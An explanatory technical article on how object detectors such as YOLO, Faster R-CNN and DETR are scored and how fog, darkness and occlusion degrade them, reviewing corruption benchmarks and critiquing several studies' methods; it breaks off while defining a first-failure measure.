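# How well object detectors work in fog, at night and behind obstructions: the tests and what they find

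## How detectors are scored, and what fog, darkness and occlusion do to an image

An object detector is a program that finds things such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in a camera image and marks where each one is. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging software rely on detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks that learn the task from labelled photographs, most of which show clear conditions. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) observed in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* that engineers design cameras and vision algorithms mainly for clear weather, although anything that works outdoors will meet bad weather. A detector that scores well on clear pictures may do much worse when fog washes out the scene, when little light reaches the camera, or when a parked van hides most of a pedestrian.

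### What a detector puts out

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four numbers define the box, usually the two coordinates of one corner, the width and the height (Ramos and Sappa, 2025, *A Decade of You Only Look Once (YOLO) for Object Detection*). The three dominant families of detector design produce this output in different ways.

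YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", predicts all its boxes in one pass over the image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original version, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and uses the cell containing an object's centre to predict that object. Each cell predicts two boxes and a single set of class probabilities, which makes 98 boxes per image, and the network processed 45 images a second on a graphics card of the time. It struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell can predict only one class and because the network shrinks the image several times before predicting. Later versions changed most of these details but kept the single pass. Most of them finish by deleting boxes that overlap a box with a higher confidence score, though *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version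 that can run without this step.

Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify what is in them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A small network slides over a map of image features and, at each position, scores how likely each of nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes is to contain an object of any kind. A second network takes the features inside the highest-scoring boxes, about 300 per image, assigns a class to each and adjusts the box's edges. With a large underlying network, the system processed 5 images a second.

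The third family uses transformers, networks that can use every part of an image to interpret every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first prominent detector of this kind. DETR has a fixed set of learned vectors, called "object queries", each of which produces either one box or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. DETR was more accurate than Faster R-CNN on large objects but less accurate on small ones.

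### From boxes to a score

A predicted box counts as correct or not depending on its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The same error in position lowers IoU more for small objects. If a predicted box is the right size but 4 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 96/104, or about 0.92, when the box is 100 pixels wide, and 8/16, or 0.50, when it is 12 pixels wide. Distant cars and pedestrians are small in the image, so a blur that barely lowers the IoU for a nearby object can lower it enough for a distant one that the detection counts as a miss.

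At a given IoU threshold, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The miss rate is one minus recall. Both precision and recall depend on the minimum confidence a box needs to be counted. Lowering this cut-off lets in more boxes, which can only raise recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) combines the results from all cut-offs into one number. In the procedure described in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), the scorer matches boxes to objects by IoU, sorts the boxes by confidence, computes precision and recall after each box in turn, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

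Suppose a test contains four real cars and a detector outputs five boxes. With the IoU threshold at 0.50, the sorted list looks like this:

| Confidence | IoU with a real car | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

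The detector never finds the fourth car, so recall stops at 0.75. To smooth out the zigzags in the curve, scorers replace the precision at each recall level with the best precision at that level or any higher one. That gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Benchmarks calculate the area slightly differently. The PASCAL VOC 2007 challenge averaged the precision at 11 recall levels, while COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes on which most detectors are now compared, uses 101.

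Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. In mAP50, a box counts if its IoU is 0.50 or more. The stricter mAP50-95, which COCO introduced, averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For the five boxes above, AP is 0.69 at the two lowest thresholds, 0.50 at the next three, 0.25 at the four after that and zero at 0.95. The same boxes therefore score 0.69 on mAP50 and 0.39 on mAP50-95. Papers often multiply these scores by 100. On COCO, which consists of ordinary photographs, Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, reports an mAP of 40.9 for the smallest of the model's five sizes and 57.5 for the largest (Jocher and colleagues).

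AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can miss failures that matter in bad weather. If every score in the table were halved, the AP would still be 0.69, but driving software that discards boxes scoring below 0.50 would detect no cars. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) also criticises AP for not indicating which cut-off to use, although any working system has to pick one. The same paper describes a problem with rare classes. COCO's 2017 validation images contain nine toasters, so detecting or missing a single toaster changes recall by eleven points. Small collections of foggy or night-time photographs can have the same problem.

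### Fog

Fog droplets do two things to the light on its way to a camera. They scatter some of the object's own light out of the path, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The standard model of a foggy picture has one term for each:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the fog dims light per metre. As d increases, t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and the pixel shifts from its clear-air value to the colour of the fog.

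Meteorologists measure fog by visibility, the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Since t = exp(−β·d), visibility is roughly 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility under 1 km, which Sakaridis and colleagues calculate puts β at 0.003 per metre or more. Researchers commonly simulate fog with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. *SynFog* (2024), a collection of computer-rendered driving scenes, uses these three values, as do the artificially fogged street scenes on which *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors.

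| β (per metre) | Visibility | t at 20 m | t at 50 m | t at 100 m | t at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Doubling the distance squares the transmission, so distant objects vanish first and rather suddenly. Detectors need contrast, such as the difference in brightness between a dark car and the lighter road surface right beside it. Both are at the same distance and receive the same amount of fog light, so the A term cancels when one pixel is subtracted from the other, leaving the clear-air difference multiplied by t. If the car has a brightness of 40 and the road 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the difference is 60 in clear air. In the densest of the three fogs, it is about 40 at 20 m and about 8 at 100 m. The car at 100 m is also a fifth as tall in the image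 as it was at 20 m and covers a twenty-fifth of the area.

In principle, anyone who knew A and t exactly could solve the equation for J and recover the clear picture. But this requires dividing by t, which at a transmission of 0.14 multiplies every error in the recorded brightness by about seven. Cameras also round brightness to whole steps, so two surfaces that differ by fewer than seven steps in clear air may be recorded at the same step in that fog. If they are, no later processing of the single picture can separate them.

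The model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that A is the same across the whole picture. Sakaridis and colleagues note that the second assumption is generally true only by day. At night the light comes from street lamps and headlights, and the fog glows around each of them. *SynFog* therefore renders every scene twice, once under the sky alone and once with lamps added.

### Night

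Fog adds unwanted light to an image, whereas darkness leaves too little light to measure well. Photons arrive at random moments, so two equally bright patches of road will not deliver exactly the same number during one exposure. The count follows a Poisson distribution, so its typical random variation, called shot noise, is the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. At 100 photons the variation is 10%, and at 4 it is 50%. The signal-to-noise ratio of any camera therefore cannot exceed the square root of the signal. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives this limit for car sensors. Better hardware cannot remove it, because even a perfect sensor has shot noise (*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, 2021).

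Real sensors add read noise when their electronics convert the collected charge into a voltage. Its size does not depend on the light, so it is negligible by day and serious at night. Read noise equivalent to 5 electrons hardly affects a pixel that has collected 10,000 electrons, but it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel that has collected 9 from 3 to about 1.5. The camera then turns these raw readings into a colour picture and brightens them, which amplifies the noise along with the scene. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) imitates night images in this order, adding both kinds of noise to the raw signal and then applying the camera's processing.

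A camera can reduce noise in the dark by collecting more photons. *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) explains that the number collected depends on the size of the sensor and the length of the exposure. A car maker cannot enlarge the sensor much, so the exposure gets longer and moving objects blur. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second travels 15 cm during a 30-millisecond exposure, which smears the thin parts of the bicycle into the background. A shorter exposure would reduce the blur but leave more noise in the image.

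Lamps can make other parts of the same picture too bright. A headlight can push a pixel to its maximum value, and any further detail there is lost. Some of the lamp's light also scatters inside the lens or off dirt on the windscreen, which brightens the surrounding area and reduces its contrast. A pedestrian beside an oncoming headlight may lose contrast much as if in fog, while one a few metres to the side is too dark, so no single exposure suits both.

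### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of an object without changing the light. Ramos and Sappa list it among the persistent difficulties of detection because it reduces the visible information from which a network can extract features. When a parked car hides all but a pedestrian's head and shoulders, a network that has learned to rely on legs loses the evidence it uses most.

Occlusion also causes errors because detectors use rectangular boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN classifies whatever lies inside the proposed box. If a pedestrian is standing behind a car, a box around the whole body may be more than half car door, so the features that reach the classifier describe a car at least as well as they describe a person. If the detector instead draws its box around the visible head and shoulders, the detection can still be scored as a miss. When the label covers the full body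 and 40% of that area is visible, even a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of only 0.40. An object cut off by the edge of the image is also missing parts, but its box doesn't contain features from an object in front of it.

Occlusion also causes problems for one-pass detectors. In the original YOLO design, two people standing one behind the other may have their centres in the same grid cell, which predicts only two boxes, with one assigned to each object. The step that removes overlapping boxes can also delete a correct box for the person behind.

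### Lost information and domain shift

A detector can miss a car in fog for two reasons. The image may no longer contain enough information to show that the car is there, or the information may still be there but the network cannot use it because the image looks unlike anything in its training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test images domain shift. More varied training can fix domain shift, but lost information calls for a better camera, another kind of sensor or slower driving.

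Snow is a fairly clean example of domain shift. Michaelis and colleagues show a picture with artificial snow added in which Faster R-CNN failed to recognise objects that a person can still see plainly, so the image still contained the information needed to recognise them. By contrast, a car at 200 m in the densest fog in the table above keeps only 2% of its contrast, which is too little for any amount of training to help much.

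Night is somewhere between the two, and the evidence is harder to interpret. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, trained YOLOv3, a 2018 member of the YOLO family, on several collections of driving scenes and scored it separately by day and by night. Its mAP50 was 66.8 by day and 41.7 by night on the nuScenes collection, and 68.9 and 36.5 on A*3D. They also trained a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses and needs no daylight. That detector scored slightly higher by night than by day (57.9 against 55.4 on nuScenes). YOLOv3's lower scores at night were therefore due to the camera images, and not simply to harder scenes with more distant or more crowded traffic.

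Some of the detector's drop in performance at night may be due to its training data rather than to information destroyed by darkness. Both training sets included night images, but these made up only about a tenth of the training images in nuScenes and about a quarter in A*3D, so the network still learned mostly from daylight. Training on far more night images would show how much of the gap is due to domain shift. The remaining gap would be only an upper limit on the lost information, because a better network or better training might close more of it.

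In the most common experiment, the source-only test, researchers train a detector on clear images and run it unchanged on foggy or dark ones. The result shows how such a detector might perform on the road in fog, but it cannot separate the drop in performance caused by lost information from the drop caused by domain shift.

### Relative drop and retained share

Two ratios describe the loss. The relative drop is the clear score minus the adverse score, divided by the clear score. The retained share is the adverse score divided by the clear score, so the two add up to 1. Michaelis and colleagues average the adverse score over many kinds of degradation and call the resulting retained share relative performance under corruption (rPC).

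Neither ratio measures how good a detector is in fog. A detector with an mAP of 60 in clear weather and 36 in fog would retain 60% of its score, while one with 30 and 24 would retain 80%. The second would look far more robust, even though it scores 12 points lower in fog. In tests by Mirza and colleagues, YOLOv3 retained 62% of its daytime score at night on both nuScenes and Waymo, another collection of driving scenes, but its night score was 41.7 on nuScenes and 21.9 on Waymo. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by the adverse score and report the clear score and the ratio next to it, which seems the right order of importance.

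Reporting habits make these ratios hard to compare between papers. Authors often write "per cent" when they mean points. For example, Mirza and colleagues put the loss in rain at about 6% mAP, but YOLOv3's score on nuScenes fell from 66.8 by day to 60.2 in rain, which is a drop of 6.6 points, or 10% in relative terms. The ratio also depends on which score is used as the clear baseline. Dividing the nuScenes night score by the score on the whole validation set, which includes night and rain, raises the retained share from 62% to 65%.

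The choice of mAP can matter far more than that. In the example with four cars and five boxes, fog might leave every confidence score unchanged but make the boxes less exact, so that the three correct ones now have IoUs of 0.77, 0.62 and 0.52. At a threshold of 0.50, all three still count, so AP stays at 0.69 and the retained share is 100%. Averaged over the ten thresholds, AP falls from 0.39 to 0.24, and the retained share is 63%.

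## Benchmarks built from artificially degraded images

The easiest way to test a detector in bad conditions is to take clear photographs that already have labels, use software to make a degraded copy of each one, and run the same detector on both. Researchers call the change a corruption. The traffic, the distances and the true boxes stay the same, so a lower score on the copies must come from the corruption. Comparisons of real photographs, such as the day and night tests by Mirza and colleagues, lack this control because the streets and the traffic differ as well. However, how well results from degraded copies apply to real weather depends on how well the software imitates fog or snow.

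### PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

Michaelis and colleagues set the pattern for most of this work in 2019. They built three benchmarks by corrupting the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and the validation images of COCO and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark for programs that assign one label to a whole picture. There are fifteen, in four groups:

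| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | lower contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Software applies each corruption at five severities, so every photograph yields 75 degraded copies. The 5,000 validation images of COCO become 375,000.

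The developer trains a detector on ordinary images and may not use any of the fifteen corruptions in training. Otherwise the score would reflect practice on those particular corruptions, and the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector copes with unfamiliar ones. Four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and stronger colours) are available for tuning. The developer then scores the detector on the clean images, which gives P_clean, and on each corruption c at each severity s, which gives P_c,s. Two formulas summarise the results:

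mPC = (1/15) · Σ_c [(1/5) · Σ_s P_c,s]

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average of the 75 scores on corrupted images. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the score on clean images. The performance score, P, is mAP50 on PASCAL and mAP50-95 on COCO and Cityscapes.

The mPC averages over so many corruptions that it is a poor measure of performance in fog, and it doesn't directly measure performance at night. Only snow, frost and fog are weather in the usual sense. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so the closest corruption to darkness is shot noise, and no corruption puts one object in front of another. If a detector gained 10 points on each of the three kinds of noise and lost 10 points on each of snow, frost and fog, its mPC would stay the same, so anyone choosing a detector for a foggy road needs the separate fog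 score.

### What the 2019 detectors lost

| Detector | Test images | Clean score | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | PASCAL | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest ResNeXt | COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
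| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | COCO | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt are backbones, the parts of a network that turn the picture into features. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL, rPC is 48.6 / 80.5 = 0.604, so the detector kept about 60% of its score on clean images.

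Michaelis and colleagues link the much lower figure on Cityscapes to its many small objects. This fits with how quickly IoU falls when a small box is slightly misplaced. Part of the gap between PASCAL and the other two datasets may come from PASCAL's more lenient mAP50 scoring.

A higher rPC did not always mean a smaller loss in points. With a stronger backbone, Faster R-CNN gained about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its loss stayed near 18 points while its rPC rose from 50% to 57%. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the test, had a stronger backbone and extra training data. Its rPC was 65%, but it lost 17.9 points, the same as the Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone, so its lead over that model was no larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. Cascade R-CNN, which adds more elaborate processing after the backbone, improved on clean images but lost more points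 under corruption. The paper concludes that robustness depends mainly on the backbone, since later stages cannot recover information the backbone failed to encode.

None of the baselines is a YOLO model. The most similar is RetinaNet, which also predicts boxes in one pass, and it did about as well as Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. The results are also seven years old. Hybrid Task Cascade, then the state of the art, scored 50.6 on clean COCO images, and the largest YOLO26 now scores about 7 points higher.

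### Training on stylised images

The same paper tested a way to reduce the loss by changing only the training images. An algorithm repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a car kept its outline but no longer had the usual texture of metal, glass and rubber. Earlier work on image classification had found that networks trained on such pictures rely more on shape. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on stylised images alone, and on both together. Each cell gives the clean score followed by mPC:

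| Training images | PASCAL | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised only | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both raised mPC in every case, by 41% on Cityscapes, and lowered scores on clean images by at most 1.7 points. The ordinary detector lost 24 points on the corrupted Cityscapes images, and training on both recovered 5 of them. Because the test images did not change, at least those 5 points were lost to domain shift.

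On COCO, training only on stylised images raised rPC, the ratio of a detector's score on corrupted images to its score on clean ones, from 50.2% to 65.6%. But the detector did worse on both kinds of image, and the ratio rose only because the clean score fell by a larger proportion.

### Do artificial corruptions predict real weather?

Michaelis and colleagues argue that detectors that do better on their benchmarks also do better under natural distortions. They checked this with the three training schemes. For real weather they used BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos with labels for weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it in rain and snow, then trained it on daytime images and tested it at night. For fog they ran the Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, at the three attenuation coefficients from 0.005 to 0.02 per metre. All the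 scores are mAP50-95:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rainy | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snowy | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.005 | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.01 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
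| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

Training on both kinds of image beat ordinary training in every adverse condition, as it did on the benchmarks. But most of the strongest results come from Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues made by applying the fog equation to clear photographs. Those results therefore show only that performance on one set of computed degradations predicts performance on another.

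The evidence from real photographs is weaker. The rain test provides little evidence because many of the BDD100K images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, and the ordinary detector lost just 0.2 points on them. Combined training gained 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night. These gains are smaller partly because there was less loss to recover. The share of lost points recovered is a fairer measure, but it was also lower on real photographs, at 14% in snow and 12% at night, compared with 42% in the densest artificial fog and 21% on the corrupted Cityscapes images.

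One benchmark result also reversed on real roads at night. The detector trained only on stylised images retained a larger share of its clean score than the ordinary detector on all three benchmarks, but a slightly smaller share on real roads at night (70.0% against 71.7%).

All of this evidence comes from one detector design trained in three ways. To show that a benchmark predicts performance in real weather, researchers would want to rank many different detectors on both the benchmark and real-weather images and see whether the rankings agree. A more direct check is to train detectors on BDD100K and test them on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The 2019 evidence gives reason to expect that a large gain in mPC will bring some gain on the road, but not an equally large one.

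The fog corruption in PASCAL-C and COCO-C is cruder than the fog in Foggy Cityscapes. Ordinary photographs do not record distance, so the software lays a cloudy random pattern over the whole picture. A car 10 metres away can lose as much contrast as one 100 metres away, whereas in real fog the distant car fades first. Weather also changes the scene itself. Wet roads reflect headlights, drivers slow down and leave larger gaps, and pedestrians put up umbrellas. Editing a photograph adds fog or snowflakes but leaves the dry road and fine-weather traffic unchanged.

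### YOLO versions on edited traffic images

Later researchers applied the method to YOLO, with mixed care. Patel, Agrawal and Nguyen tested eight models from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Object Detectors in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2024). They took 9,700 images from three driving collections and used standard image-editing libraries to add rain, fog, snow, sun flare and shadow, as well as three combinations. The scores, which measure how well the boxes overlap, fell furthest when fog and snow came together:

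| Model | Shadow | Fog | Fog and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n (small) | 0.897 | 0.380 | 0.230 |
| YOLOv5x (large) | 0.897 | 0.611 | 0.512 |
| YOLOv7-e6e (large) | 0.643 | 0.630 | 0.531 |
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.594 | 0.418 | 0.266 |
| YOLOv8x (large) | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.520 |

The ranking of the models is unreliable because Patel and colleagues used the output of YOLOv5s on the clean images as the "ground truth", instead of human labels. A detector that found a pedestrian YOLOv5s had missed would score lower for it, and models that share the design and training of YOLOv5s have an advantage. The shadow scores seem to reflect this advantage. Shadows hardly change the picture, yet both YOLOv5 models score 0.897 and no other model scores above 0.643. The two YOLOv5 models also have identical scores to three decimals under shadow, under sun flare and under both together. This is probably a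 copying error, because the two networks differ so much in size.

Only the comparison between small and large models of the same version is still usable. YOLOv8n scored 55% lower on the mixture of fog and snow than on shadow, while YOLOv8x scored 13% lower. Both were tested against the same flawed labels, so the labels are unlikely to explain the difference. This is the most useful result in the paper because small models are the ones that fit on cheap hardware in cameras and cars.

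A larger successor from the same group fixed the labelling. Tran-Le, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Roads*, collected about 50,000 labelled traffic images from the United States, China, India and Germany and produced twelve altered versions of each, 600,000 in all. Eight have a single effect, such as haze, night or a cracked windscreen, and four combine two. The group ran twelve pretrained detectors on them, including seven YOLO versions, and scored them with mAP50 on six classes of road users, vehicles and traffic lights:

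| Detector | Clear | Haze | Night | Haze and night | Relative drop, haze and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-x6 | 43.5 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 33.9 | 22% |
| YOLOv6-l6 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 18% |
| YOLOv8-x | 38.4 | 34.9 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 26% |
| YOLO11-x | 38.8 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.7 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 27.3 | 31% |
| DETR | 34.9 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 77% |

The paper's percentages do not always match its scores. For example, it lists DETR's drop in haze as 19%, but a fall from 34.9 to 16.0 is a drop of 54%.

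YOLO11-x, the newest YOLO version, scored below YOLOv5-x6 and YOLOv6-l6 in clear conditions and lost a larger share of its score at night. There were also large differences between classes that the overall figures don't show. At night YOLO11-x fell only from 64.1 to 59.9 on cars, but from 41.7 to 29.1 on people and from 33.2 to 15.5 on traffic lights. Tran-Le and colleagues suggest that detectors mistake other bright spots for traffic lights.

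The way the group made each effect limits what these results show. The haze is a smooth random pattern blended into the picture that ignores distance, so YOLOv6-l6's loss of only 8% in haze does not mean that it would find distant cars in fog. The group made the night scenes with an image generator trained to turn day into night. The generator tended to add several moon-like spots to the sky, so the group darkened the sky beforehand. A generator can also redraw or erase a small, distant traffic light but leave its label in place, and the detector is then marked wrong for missing an object that is no longer in the image.

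DETR's collapse needs similar caution. The scoring discards every box with a confidence below 0.25 before computing AP, so a detector whose confidence drops in haze can lose points for objects it still finds and ranks correctly. Scoring with a low cut-off would show how much of DETR's loss comes from this. Other tests do not show transformers to be especially fragile, so the result may reflect this model and this cut-off more than transformer detectors in general.

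*Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025) is the smallest of these studies and covers the most recent YOLO versions. Researchers at Széchenyi István University in Hungary labelled 558 frames from a short drive around their campus and added simulated water droplets, mud and sun glare at five levels. They compared YOLOv8 through YOLOv12 at strict IoU thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. YOLOv10 most often had the best precision and the best balance of precision and recall, while YOLOv12 sometimes had better recall in heavy mud and glare.

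The droplet and mud levels set how likely the software was to alter an image at all, not how severe the soiling was. At the lowest mud level, about four frames in five stayed clean, and even at the highest droplet level about half did. Each score therefore averages clean and soiled frames, in proportions that change with the level. The researchers made the droplets with a function written to imitate fog. With so few frames, all from one drive, a count of which version won most often is weak evidence that YOLOv10 copes better with a dirty lens.

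### Recent YOLO versions on corrupted COCO images

Tests on corrupted COCO images benefit from human labels and many kinds of scene. A second benchmark called COCO-C appeared in 2024, along with a driving counterpart, BDD100K-C. Both use sixteen corruptions modelled on faults in a camera and its electronics, such as a broken focus motor, dead pixels or a bad cable. The 2024 study tested twelve detectors from the two-stage, one-pass and transformer families. Corruptions that change colours were particularly damaging, and a high mAP on clean images did not guarantee robustness. The transformers missed fewer objects than the other two families, although DETR's scores on the hazy traffic images would suggest the opposite.

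In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) combined these sixteen faults with nineteen corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C and 24 distortions from research on how people judge picture quality. They applied all 59 at five levels to the COCO validation images and tested YOLOv10-m on the degraded images, with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR as further checks. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally hurt detection more than the picture-quality distortions, and some camera faults made detection fail abruptly. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) also compared medium-sized versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 with RT-DETR and found that all four declined in much the same way as severity rose. On this evidence, choosing a newer YOLO version or a transformer does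 not remove the problem that the 2019 benchmarks measured.

*VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested YOLO-World, a YOLO model that takes class names as text, without adaptation on the fifteen corruptions of the original COCO-C. The model's mAP approached zero under severe Gaussian, shot and impulse noise and severe pixelation. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, in which YOLO models trained on COCO coped better with changes in lighting than with noise or strong blur. Models trained on a simpler set of tool pictures handled blur better, apparently because the tools kept their overall structure and colour.

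Together, the two results suggest that a test that only darkens daytime photographs will be too easy. Real night images are also noisy, and the noise may harm detection more than the darkness does.

How much a corruption changes an image's pixels poorly predicts how much it harms detection. On PASCAL-C, Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and added brightness change the whole picture but leave edges and shapes recognisable, while impulse noise alters relatively few pixels but breaks up the fine detail that the network uses.

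### What a severity level means

Benchmarks number their severities from 1 to 5. Becker and colleagues checked whether it makes sense to compare different kinds of degradation at the same level, such as "severity 3" fog and "severity 3" blur, by measuring how far each level departs from the clean picture. One of their measures, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from the clean and degraded pictures. It is 0 for identical pictures and grows as they look less alike.

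| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C style | 0.329 | 0.513 | 0.664 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C style | 0.206 | 0.311 | 0.404 |
| Fog, camera-fault benchmark of 2024 | 0.155 | 0.481 | 0.690 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 0.171 | 0.402 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian blur, picture-quality set | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.491 |

By this measure, the weakest Gaussian noise changes the picture more than fog at level 3. Level 3 blur from the picture-quality set is slightly weaker than level 1 blur from the ImageNet-C family, and level 1 blur from the picture-quality set leaves the image unchanged. Two papers that both report a YOLO model's score under "Gaussian blur, severity 3" may therefore have run quite different tests. The severity levels also don't correspond to physical quantities. Fog at level 3 has no visibility in metres, so nobody can look up which level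 matches the fog on a real road.

Elastic transform, one of the original fifteen corruptions, warps the picture and moves the objects in it, but the software leaves the ground-truth boxes where they were. A detector can therefore score lower for correctly locating a displaced car. The severity levels are also out of order, since level 2 changes the image more than level 5 as measured by LPIPS (0.511 against 0.404). Elastic transform has a one-fifteenth weight in every mPC score calculated under the original protocol.

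## Tests that raise the severity step by step

The mPC score averages over five severities, and the average hides the severity at which a detector stops working. Suppose two detectors both have an mAP of 56 on clear images and produce these scores as fog thickens:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
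| Detector B | 55 | 54 | 52 | 30 | 9 | 40 |

Two detectors, A and B, could get the same mPC and rPC for fog even if A's accuracy declines steadily while B's barely drops up to level 3 and then collapses. Only the full curve of accuracy against severity shows this difference. B would suit a company that parks its vehicles when fog reaches level 4, and A would suit one that has to keep driving in the thickest fog.

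Three studies from 2026 raised the severity in steps, and each defined failure differently. One recorded when a detector first changed its answer, another tracked the fall in mAP, and the third checked whether detectors recognised a stop sign in time for a car to brake.

### The first failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, searched for the weakest fog, rain or darkness that makes a detector change its answer. Software adds the condition to a clear picture at a strength i between 0 (no change) and 1 (the strongest effect it can produce). Two answers agree if they give the object the same class and their boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. The first failure coefficient (FFC) of a picture is the smallest strength at which the answer stops agreeing with the one for the clear picture. The average first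 failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all N test pictures:

FFC(x) = min { i : M(x) and M(φ(x, i)) disagree }

AFFC = (1/N) · Σ_x FFC(x)

Here x is the clear picture, φ(x, i) is the same picture with the condition added at strength i, and M is the detector's output.

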